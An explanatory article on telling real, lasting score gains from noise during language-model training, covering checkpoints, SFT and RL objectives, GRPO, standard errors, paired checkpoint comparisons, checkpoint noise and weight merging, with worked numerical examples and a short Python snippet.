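# How to tell whether gains during model training last

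## What a training curve records and what it means for a gain to last

A language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those weights in many small steps, each meant to improve a quantity called the training objective. A run may take anything from a few dozen steps to many thousands. Along the way, developers measure the model and plot its scores against the number of steps, producing a graph called a training curve. When the curve rises, for example from 30 per cent of problems solved at the start to 50 per cent now, people tend to conclude that the model has improved and the training worked.

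That reading may be right, but the rise may also come from a lucky measurement or from the model finding a way to score well without the skill, or it may be a temporary peak that disappears with further training. Telling these possibilities apart requires evidence beyond the curve and agreement on what "lasting" means, since the word covers at least four different claims.

### Checkpoints

The training software saves the model's weights at chosen steps. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and anyone who has it can ask the model new questions as it was at that step, even months later. A run's checkpoints and their scores form its trajectory. An endpoint comparison uses only the first and last checkpoints.

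How many checkpoints remain after a training run depends on a setting that is easy to overlook. *Trainer features*, from Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used training software, describes the options. By default, the software saves a checkpoint every fixed number of updates and keeps them all, but a developer can choose to keep only the most recent few, or only the one with the best score on a chosen metric. Keeping only the best saves disk space, but the developer then can't check whether neighbouring checkpoints did nearly as well. The software can also test the model before the first step, which gives the curve a true starting point, but the developer has to switch this on.

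### Two kinds of training

Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and then train it further in later stages. Two kinds of later training matter here.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model trains on example answers that people or another model have written. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, give the usual objective, a loss that training tries to make small:

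$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ a question, $y_i$ its example answer, and $p_\theta$ the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable. It doesn't measure whether the model gets the question right when it writes its own answer. To measure that, researchers have to let the model write full answers and then mark them. This is slow and expensive, so they often track the loss during SFT and measure accuracy at only a few checkpoints.

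In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers. A grader gives each answer a number, the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) states the objective in a common form:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}]$$

The first term is the average reward over answers $y$ that the model, $\pi_\theta$, produces. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\theta_0}$. Many recent runs drop the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero.

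For a maths problem, the grader can be a short program that compares the final answer with the known one. No such program exists for a letter of condolence, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its score as the reward. This score is a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the developers want. To check the proxy, they need a gold score, a separate and more trusted measure that is not used in training.

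### One small run, from prompt to plotted point

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents an RL run small enough to follow by hand. The run trains Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, an open model with about half a billion weights, on maths problems, and takes about a day on eight graphics processors. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. The question and all the numbers below are invented.

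The software draws a prompt: what is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20? The model writes four answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. One ends in 210, which is correct, and the others in 200, 190 and 400. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then works out an advantage for each answer, meaning how much better it did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

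The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update changes the weights to make the text of the correct answer more probable and the text of the others less probable. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. A correct total therefore gets as much credit if the model reached it through two errors that cancelled out as if it added correctly. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the comparison would not have affected the update.

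The software does this for a whole batch of questions at once, then changes the weights to complete one step. It also logs the average reward. Suppose the batch has 32 questions with four answers each, and 40 of the 128 answers are correct. The software plots 0.31 at step 1. This point describes the model before the update, because that model wrote the answers. At step 2, the updated model answers 32 other questions and gets 50 of the 128 answers right, so the curve rises to 0.39. The model may have improved, but after a single step it is more likely that the second batch was easier.

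At step 100 the software saves a checkpoint. The developer loads it, tests it on a fixed set of questions, and plots the share it answers correctly against the step number. Repeating this at steps 200, 300 and so on produces a second, steadier curve. Because every checkpoint gets the same questions, a change in the score cannot come from a change in the questions.

### Training reward, validation score and test score

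The training reward is the average that the software logs from each batch. The steadier curve shows a validation score, which comes from questions that belong to the same collection but that the developer has kept out of training. A test score comes from a separate exam, ideally one nobody consults until all choices about the run are final.

These scores can be based on very different numbers of answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained on batches of 48 maths questions with 16 answers each, so each point on the training-reward curve summarised 768 answers. For validation, they set aside 1,000 randomly chosen questions and collected 16 answers to each every 100 steps, or 16,000 answers per point. They also tested on problems from outside the collection, using AIME-24, a set from an American mathematics competition.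 Their runs went through the training questions several times, which is a good reason to hold some questions out, because a model may simply remember a question it has already trained on.

If the training reward climbs and the validation score does not, the likely explanation is overfitting, meaning that the model has improved on the questions it practised but not on new ones of the same kind. A rising validation score is evidence against overfitting but not against a faulty grader, because the same grader usually marks both sets, and a trick that fools it on one will fool it on the other. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overfitting, where scores on the same task separate between training and validation questions, from overoptimization, where the model gets better at earning the proxy reward but past some point gets worse at what the developers wanted. A gold score can expose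 overoptimization, while questions kept out of training do little to reveal it.

### Four questions behind the word "lasting"

Suppose that a validation score has gone from 40 to 50 per cent over a run. Somebody asks whether the gain will last.

Someone who asks whether a gain will last may mean whether it will reappear when we measure the same checkpoint again. The weights are fixed, so any difference between two measurements comes from the measuring. Part of it is prediction noise, since the model gives different answers to the same question on different tries. Part is data noise, since the test holds only a sample of the questions it might have held. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that every checkpoint on a training curve is normally tested on the same questions, so the curve doesn't show data noise, and a smooth curve doesn't mean that this noise is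 small. Running the same test twice doesn't show it either. A stricter check uses new questions of the same kind.

Someone who asks whether a gain lasts may mean whether it will hold through the rest of the run. Answering this requires several later checkpoints, because scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints and a single lower score is weak evidence that the gain has been lost. The answer applies only to the steps that were run, since a gain that holds until step 1,000 may be gone by step 10,000.

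People who ask whether a gain lasts may mean whether it carries over to other measures of the same ability. Which measures count is a matter of judgement, and two that look almost identical can give different results. Jin and colleagues trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24, with every face card worth 10. During SFT, the models' accuracy under those rules kept rising, but their accuracy under a variant in which the jack, queen and king counted as 11, 12 and 13 peaked early and then fell.

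Finally, they may want to know whether the gain will survive later training. Developers commonly follow SFT with RL, and they or their customers may train the model further after release. Persistence is the share of the gain that remains afterwards. If 7 of the 10 points remain, persistence is 70 per cent. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a small check of persistence. A model given an extra stage of training before SFT led an otherwise identical model by about two points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and kept the lead at every measurement over 20 steps of RL. With so few steps and a single run of each model, this shows little more than that the advantage was not lost immediately. The kind of later training also matters. In the comparisons in *Retaining by Doing*, SFT on a new task reduced the models' performance on other tasks more than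 RL did.

These questions can have different answers. In an invented example, a model trains by RL on arithmetic word problems, and its validation score rises from 40 to 58 per cent by step 400. At step 1,000 it scores 57. Measuring that last checkpoint again gives 56, and a fresh set of problems from the same publisher gives 55. After the company trains the model to handle customer complaints, it still scores 54 on word problems. But on word problems from a different publisher, the trained model scores 42, compared with 41 for the original model. The model has learned to use every number it sees, because the first publisher never includes superfluous ones. That method fails on the second publisher's problems, which contain many irrelevant numbers, such as train times and house numbers.

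Whether this gain is false depends on the claim. The model did become better at that publisher's problems, and the improvement lasts. But it would be false to say it became better at arithmetic word problems in general, and further tests on those problems from the first publisher would never have revealed this.

### False gains and real gains that are later lost

A gain is false when the score rises but the ability it is meant to measure does not. If a model acquires the ability and later loses it, the gain was real but transient. The difference matters in practice because a developer who kept a checkpoint saved while the model had the ability can still use it.

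A skill that the model gained and then lost may look the same on a training curve as a lucky measurement. Scores of 30, 45 and 30 at successive checkpoints could come from either, and comparing only the first and last scores shows no change in both cases. Retesting the middle checkpoint with fresh questions helps distinguish them. A score near 45 means that the model was better at that step, at least on questions of this kind. If the score is near 30, the model probably never improved.

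The clearest evidence that models can lose real abilities during training comes from very small models. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained some labelled examples and then a character to label, so a network could either copy the label from a matching example or remember it from training. The researchers tested copying alone by assigning labels arbitrarily, so that remembering labels from training would not help. The networks became good at copying and later lost the ability, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier team had used the same settings but stopped before the peak and seen no decline. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the loss of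 the ability to another strategy that gradually replaced copying, and found a change to the training data that preserved the ability. These experiments on toy networks and artificial data show that training can remove a real ability even as the training loss improves, but they don't show how often this happens in large language models.

A lost gain may also be recoverable. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Kotha and colleagues in which further training changed which task the model inferred it was facing but left the underlying capability in place. In the card-game experiments of Jin and colleagues, one model's accuracy under the altered rules fell from a peak of 17.5 per cent to 9.0 per cent by the end of SFT, and a later stage of RL raised it to 15.4 per cent. The researchers picked the peak checkpoint because it had the highest score,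 so 17.5 per cent probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat, and the true fall was probably somewhat smaller. They also found that when SFT had gone on too long, RL recovered only part of what the model had lost.

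## Measurement error in a single score

A checkpoint may score three points higher than the previous one, then lose two of those points when developers rerun the test. Developers can estimate the likely size of these errors. With a little more data, they can also find out whether to reduce them by adding questions or by collecting more answers to existing questions.

### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary supply of similar questions. We want to know the model's average score over the whole supply. The test estimates this average from $N$ questions, and the standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

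Suppose each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model's true accuracy is $p$. A single score then lies $1-p$ above the average with probability $p$, and $p$ below it with probability $1-p$. Its variance, the average squared distance, is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)$. Averaging $N$ independent scores divides the variance by $N$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

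$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

In practice the measured accuracy stands in for $p$. If a model solves half of 500 problems, its score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 45.6 to 54.4 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems.

The factor 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it usually produces intervals that are much too narrow below a few hundred questions. In the extreme case where a model gets 30 out of 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

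### Data noise and prediction noise

The formula lumps together data noise and prediction noise. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly on any one try, and $\bar p$ the average of these probabilities. Wang splits the total variance using a standard identity, the law of total variance, which for right-or-wrong scores becomes

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

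The first sum is the data variance, which grows as the questions vary more in difficulty for the model. The second is the prediction variance, which is largest when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

Suppose two models both score about 50 per cent on a test of 100 questions. One always solves the same 50 questions and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every question. Both scores have a standard error of 5 points. If we repeat the test with the same questions, the first model scores exactly 50 per cent every time, but the second model's score typically moves by about 5 points. The first model's error is therefore all data noise, and the second's is all prediction noise.

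Asking each question $K$ times and averaging the results divides the prediction variance by $K$ but leaves the data variance unchanged. In Miller's example, the probabilities $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the data variance 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

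Prediction noise can be substantial on tests where the model works through many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, in each of twelve set-ups, which combined three models, two sets of tools and two sampling temperatures. (The temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word.) Across the ten runs of each set-up, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, or pieces of text, and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. In one run it then searched a single file and failed to fix the bug, while in the other it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

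That pair ran at temperature 0, where the software should always choose the most probable next token, but rounding and the way the hardware groups its work still produced differences. Lowering the temperature is a poor remedy anyway. Miller points out that it can turn prediction noise into data noise. For example, a model that was right 60 per cent of the time on a true-or-false question becomes always right, and one that was right 40 per cent of the time becomes always wrong. Wang found this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total barely changed. The temperature can also change the score. In one set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a model's average fell from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent at temperature 0.

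By one calculation, detecting a 2-point improvement at the median level of noise takes about nine runs of each model, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These figures account only for the spread between runs on the same 500 tasks. That many runs can show a developer which model does better on those tasks, but even a thousand runs would not remove the data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks.

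### Comparing two checkpoints question by question

If one student scores 50 per cent on last year's exam and another scores 60 per cent on this year's, this year's exam may have been easier. If both students sit the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the ten-point difference, which is then stronger evidence that the second student is better.

Two checkpoints normally sit the same paper, so we should analyse the difference on each question instead of treating the two scores as unrelated. Call the earlier checkpoint $A$ and the later one $B$. The variance of the difference on a question is

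$$\mathrm{Var}[B-A] = \mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[B] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A,B]$$

and its square root divided by $\sqrt N$ is the paired standard error. The covariance is positive when both checkpoints tend to succeed on the same questions and fail on the same ones. An unpaired comparison leaves this term out and so overstates the error. Checkpoints from one run share most of their training, so they have every reason to find the same questions hard.

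Pairing removes the data noise that the checkpoints share, but it doesn't reduce prediction noise. On any given question, the luck in one checkpoint's answer is independent of the luck in the other's, so it adds nothing to the covariance. Averaging several answers to each question does reduce prediction noise, so the two methods work best together.

Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems. At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error of one score is $\sqrt{0.25/164}$, or 3.9 points. The difference between two unpaired scores has twice the variance, so its standard error is 5.5 points, and 1.96 times that is about 11 points. A smaller difference would not meet the conventional standard of $p<0.05$, which requires a gap so large that two equally good models would produce it less than one time in twenty. The rounded figures for all four combinations are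 as follows.

| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging give the same improvement here because data noise and prediction noise each make up half of the variance of a score. This holds when the probabilities $p_i$ follow a beta distribution with parameters $\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$, as Wang finds they do on many tests. In this distribution, many questions are either very easy or very hard for the model. Removing either kind of noise halves the variance of the difference, so its standard error is again $\sqrt{0.25/164}$, or 3.9 points. The variance left after removing both comes from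 real differences in which questions are hard for each model.

If two checkpoints each answer every question once, the paired standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly the ordinary standard error of one score. For two checkpoints scoring near 50 per cent on 500 questions, that is about 2.2 percentage points.

The bottom row of the table needs some caution. A true improvement of 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only about half the time. Detecting an improvement four times out of five requires it to be about 2.8 standard errors, so 2 to 4 points becomes roughly 3 to 6. HumanEval is also small enough that the warning from Bowyer and colleagues applies. The result also depends on the two models being alike. In an example from Miller with 198 questions and models less similar in which questions they tend to get wrong, sampling ten answers per question instead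 of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### What a smooth training curve can hide

Many people judge noise by eye, so if the curve wobbles by a point or so and has risen by five, they consider the rise real. Wang calls this invalid in theory because the wobble contains no data noise.

Suppose a checkpoint gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and a later one gets 52. With a different 100 questions, each score would typically shift by about 5, so the gain could come from the choice of questions. If both checkpoints always give the same answers, repeating the test can't reveal this, because it reproduces the two scores exactly. If training has converged, the curve will also stay at 52. Comparing the checkpoints question by question doesn't establish an improvement either. Even if the later checkpoint solved the same 50 questions and two more, the only evidence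 of improvement would be those two questions, and if the checkpoints were equally good, two questions on which they differed would both favor the same checkpoint half the time.

Wang also says that judging by eye is reasonable when prediction noise is much larger than data noise, because the curve then shows nearly all the error. In a pair of training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the data standard error was about one sixth of the prediction standard error. These errors combine as squares, so the total was $\sqrt{1+1/36}$, or 1.014, times the prediction error alone. Ignoring data noise would have understated the total error by just over 1 per cent. If the data standard error had been six times the prediction standard error, ignoring it would have understated the total about sixfold.

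We need several answers to each question to work out whether prediction noise or data noise is larger, so a curve made from single answers isn't enough. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger when comparing models at ordinary temperatures. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the paired data error was typically less than half the prediction error. But nearly all of this evidence comes from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and the result can reverse at low temperatures.

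### Five checkpoints instead of one

The SWE-bench runs come from *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, by Wei, Sun and colleagues, including Wang (2025). The team trained a model with 32 billion weights by RL in two ways. In the self-play run, the model inserted bugs into real software and learned to repair them. In the baseline run, it learned from bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and lasted 150 steps. The team tested checkpoints with one attempt at each of the 500 tasks.

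Self-play improved the starting model's score by 10.4 points. Wei and colleagues put the paired standard error at around 2 points, so a gain of that size is hard to attribute to measurement error. The difference between the two runs was smaller than this gain. Self-play led at every step of training, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every step was scored on the same questions.

Wang reanalysed the comparison with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores to see how much they vary. When Wang treated the two runs as unrelated, the difference was indistinguishable from noise. Pairing the questions gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, or a p-value of about 0.09. Wang then averaged each run's results on each question over five consecutive checkpoints, which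 raised the z-score to 3.5 and lowered the p-value to about 0.0005.

The increase is about what we would expect from the noise figures. Averaging five answers divides the prediction variance by five but doesn't change the data variance, so the standard error should shrink by a factor of about 2.1, and 1.7 times 2.1 is about 3.6.

The average estimates the model's performance over that stretch of training. Any one checkpoint may do better or worse, and if the model is improving quickly, the average will be too low for the last of the five. The method also treats real changes between neighbouring checkpoints as luck in the answers. Those changes can raise or lower results on many questions together, and resampling questions does not capture that variation. Resampling also doesn't show how the comparison would turn out if the team repeated both runs with different random choices. The z-score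 of 3.5 is therefore good evidence that these stretches of the two runs differed on tasks of this kind, but weaker evidence that self-play is the better method.

A difference can also be statistically significant without being useful. With enough answers, a model that gets each question right 61 per cent of the time will be significantly better than one that does so 60 per cent of the time. Wang notes that both could reach 100 per cent on true-or-false questions by answering each one many times and taking the majority answer. Training that makes a model more consistent can therefore raise its average accuracy considerably without helping someone who already takes a majority vote.

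### Questions that share a source

The calculations so far assume that questions are independent. A reading test with many questions about each passage breaks this assumption, because a model that misunderstands a passage may get most of the questions about it wrong. On DROP, which is such a test, Miller obtained a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for the grouping, compared with 0.44 when ignoring it.

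Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect using maths templates, each of which produces problems that differ only in details such as names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The effect is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. For the typical system that Qiu examined, differences between repositories accounted for only 3.4 per cent of the variance in results. Wang's error estimates do not account for grouping, so they may be somewhat too small where questions share sources.

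### A calculation for two checkpoints

With one answer per question, a developer only has to count. Suppose that on 500 questions the later checkpoint alone is right on 70 and the earlier one alone is right on 45. They agree on the other 385, which contribute nothing to the difference. The gain is $(70-45)/500$, or 5 points. Its paired standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(70+45)/500 - 0.05^2}{500}} = 0.021$$

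or 2.1 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.8 to 9.2 points. A quick approximation to the z-score is $(70-45)/\sqrt{70+45}$, which gives 2.3. If the scores were 40 and 45 per cent, an unpaired comparison would have given a standard error of 3.1 points and a z-score of 1.6, and the developer might have dismissed the gain.

When each question has several answers, the following Python code does the same job and separates the two kinds of noise. `A` and `B` are NumPy arrays of 0s and 1s for the earlier and later checkpoint, with a row for each question and a column for each answer. The questions must be in the same order in both arrays.

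```python
N, K = A.shape
d = B.mean(axis=1) - A.mean(axis=1)   # gain on each question
gain = d.mean()
se = (d.var() / N) ** 0.5             # paired standard error
low, high = gain - 1.96 * se, gain + 1.96 * se

# The next two lines need at least two answers per question
pred = (A.var(axis=1, ddof=1) + B.var(axis=1, ddof=1)).mean()
data = d.var() - pred / K
```

The last line subtracts the prediction noise that remains after averaging $K$ answers. Without this correction, Wang's estimates of the paired data variance on MATH500 were off by about 70 per cent with five answers per question, even with 2,000 resampled questions. A slightly negative result means the data variance is too small to measure with the answers available. If questions share sources, `se` must be calculated with the grouped version of the formula. The interval is also valid only if the developer chose the two checkpoints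 before seeing their scores.

Suppose that 500 questions with four answers each give a gain of 4 points, a prediction variance of 0.20 and a data variance of 0.03. The standard error is $\sqrt{(0.20/4+0.03)/500}$, or 1.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. Collecting 16 answers per question would lower the standard error to 0.9 points. More answers could never bring it below about 0.8 points, so the developer would need more questions to reduce it further.

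## Variation between checkpoints and between runs

With enough questions and answers, a developer can measure a single checkpoint's score very precisely. But this doesn't show what the score would have been fifty steps later, or in a second run with the same settings, because the weights would have been different.

### Why the weights keep moving

Each training step uses only a small batch of examples. From the batch, the software estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, and then moves them a short way in that direction:

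$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\hat g_t$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the estimate from the batch at step $t$, and $\eta$, the learning rate, controls the size of the update. If a batch happens to contain mostly geometry problems, the update favours geometry, perhaps making the model worse at algebra, and a later batch may undo this. In RL the estimate also depends on which answers the model happened to write, because it learns from those answers.

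Imagine a model with one weight, $w$, which works best when $w=0$. Each batch points back towards zero, but with a random error $\xi_t$ whose standard deviation is $s$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(w_t + \xi_t)$$

The weight keeps fluctuating around zero with a variance of $\eta s^2/(2-\eta)$, so its standard deviation is about $0.23s$ at a learning rate of 0.1 and $0.07s$ at 0.01. This is one reason developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of a run.

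Two runs that use the same batches in different orders also finish with different weights, because each update multiplies the effect of earlier errors by $1-\eta$. At a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, an error from ten steps ago has about a third of the influence of the latest one. Real models have billions of interacting weights, so these exact figures don't apply to them, but the same effects occur.

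### Measuring checkpoint noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, examined the last 30 training checkpoints of models with about a billion weights. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores spanned 1.7 points. If the 30 scores are independent and follow a bell curve, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The difference between two single checkpoints would then have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a 1-point gain would be weak evidence of progress.

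They define the noise of a benchmark as the standard deviation of the scores $m_i$ at the last $n$ checkpoints of a run, divided by their mean:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)^2}$$

The variation between checkpoints includes any prediction noise, which a developer can subtract because variances add. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across checkpoints and 1.0 point across repeated tests of the same checkpoint, changes in the model account for $\sqrt{1.5^2-1.0^2}$, or 1.1 points. This calculation also counts steady improvement as noise, so a developer whose model is still improving should subtract the trend first. Like a training curve, the calculation leaves out data noise.

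Noise alone doesn't determine whether a benchmark is useful. A wobble of one point does little harm if the models under comparison differ by twenty points, but it can hide a difference of half a point. Heineman and colleagues therefore define signal as the gap between the best and worst of a group of models that took similar amounts of computing to train, divided by the group's mean score:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|u_j-u_k|}{\bar u}, \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}$$

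Here $u_j$ is the final score of model $j$, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. In an invented example, the models score from 30 to 39 per cent with a mean of 35, so the signal is 9/35, or 0.26. If the last checkpoints of one model also average 35 and have a standard deviation of 0.7, the noise is 0.7/35, or 0.02. The SNR is then about 13.

The researchers tested whether this ratio predicts good decisions about training data. Developers often train small models on several collections of text, then train a large model on the collection that gave the best results. The researchers used models trained on 25 collections, in sizes from 60 million weights to about a billion. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they checked whether the small models came out in the same order as the billion-weight models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in the same order. Neither signal nor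 noise alone predicted it across benchmarks, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.791 ($R^2=0.626$).

The correlation is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers compared more than twenty ways of measuring signal and kept the one that predicted decisions best. Several others did almost as well, so the finding doesn't depend on that choice. The correlation also has clear exceptions. The following figures compare each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, a measure of how improbable the correct answer is according to the model. They show the SNR for models with a billion weights and the accuracy of decisions made with models of 150 million.

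| Benchmark | SNR, usual score | Correct decisions | SNR, bits per byte | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 6.6 | 83% | 44.8 | 95% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 27.9 | 68% | 61.8 | 85% |

On the two maths tests, a small model's usual score was about as useful as a coin toss, because small models solve so few of the problems that their scores are mostly noise. Bits per byte can show that a correct answer is becoming more likely long before the model writes it, but a better bits-per-byte value doesn't show that the model can solve the problem.

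Heineman and colleagues also trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also varied more between these runs, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Researchers can therefore use the last checkpoints of one run to identify benchmarks that are likely to be unstable, without training more models. They can't use those checkpoints to predict how far apart two runs will finish, because two quantities can be strongly correlated even if one is five times the other.

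### How much information thirty checkpoints carry

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints reduces checkpoint noise. When Heineman and colleagues averaged checkpoints for both small and large models, decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent. On most individual benchmarks, accuracy changed by less than a point, and on a few it fell slightly.

The benefit depends on how independent the checkpoints are. Each checkpoint is trained from the previous one's weights, so if one is unusually good at algebra, the next probably will be too. In the one-weight example, the correlation between checkpoints $k$ steps apart is $(1-\eta)^k$. For checkpoints ten steps apart, this is 0.35 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.90 at 0.01. A lower learning rate gives a smoother curve, but each new checkpoint adds less information.

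Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, give the formula for the variance of an average of $N$ correlated values, each with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, those two apart 0.25, those three apart 0.125, and so on. Most pairs among 30 checkpoints are far apart, so $\bar\rho$ is only 0.064. The formula multiplies this by 29, which makes the bracket 2.87. The average is then as precise as one from 30/2.87, or about 10, independent checkpoints, and its standard error is 1.7 times the value calculated by assuming independence. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, the average is only as precise as one from two or three independent checkpoints.

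The value of 0.5 is an illustration, and the true correlation depends on the run. Wang and colleagues argue that their checkpoints are almost independent because correlations fade exponentially with distance. This is plausible because their checkpoints were 12.5 billion tokens apart, or more than 700 updates, but they argue from theory and don't report measured correlations. A developer who saves a checkpoint every ten steps can't assume that the checkpoints are almost independent.

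Correlation also makes the noise look smaller. Five neighbouring checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9 typically show less than half of the true standard deviation, because the model changes little between them. To estimate the correlation, a developer can subtract the trend from the scores and compare each remainder with the next. With only 30 checkpoints the estimate is rough, with a standard error of nearly 0.2, so spacing the checkpoints widely is safer.

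### Averaging the weights

In checkpoint merging, a developer averages the weights of several checkpoints, instead of their scores, and tests the resulting model. If a weight is 0.20, 0.26 and 0.23 at three checkpoints, it becomes 0.23 in the merged model. Merging doesn't affect the run, because training continues from the latest unmerged checkpoint.

Wang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how steadily the scores rose. It compares every pair of checkpoints and is 1 if the later one always scores higher and about 0 if the order is random. Merging four checkpoints at a time increased tau on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On RACE, a reading test, it rose from 0.24 to 0.75, but on GSM8K it barely changed, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Merging twelve checkpoints often did worse than merging eight. On HumanEval, the programming test, tau was 0.45 without merging,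 0.79 with eight and 0.39 with twelve. Many of these differences may be due to chance. For another of the team's models, the 95 per cent interval for tau on HumanEval ran from −0.31 to 0.57.

Merging checkpoints can make a curve smoother without making it more accurate. If a developer merges the latest four checkpoints each time, two successive merged models share three checkpoints and will behave alike. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, found that the outputs of a model with 13 billion weights changed less from one checkpoint to the next as they averaged over more checkpoints. Overlap alone would produce some of that effect, and it would also smooth out a real but brief decline.

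Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing three models, one trained on maths, one on code and one on general knowledge. The models' curves kept crossing when plotted from ordinary checkpoints. After merging, each model clearly led on the benchmarks that matched its training, as expected. Merging therefore seems to have uncovered real differences between the models.

But the merged model is a different model from the checkpoints that went into it. Wang and colleagues report that it scores higher than those checkpoints do on average and can even beat the best of them, so merging does more than remove noise from the measurement. In the one-weight example, checkpoints at $w=-1$ and $w=1$ are equally far from the best value, and their average is exactly at it, even though the run wasn't there at either step. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the merged model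 approximates what the run would produce if the developer lowered the learning rate and let the weights settle.

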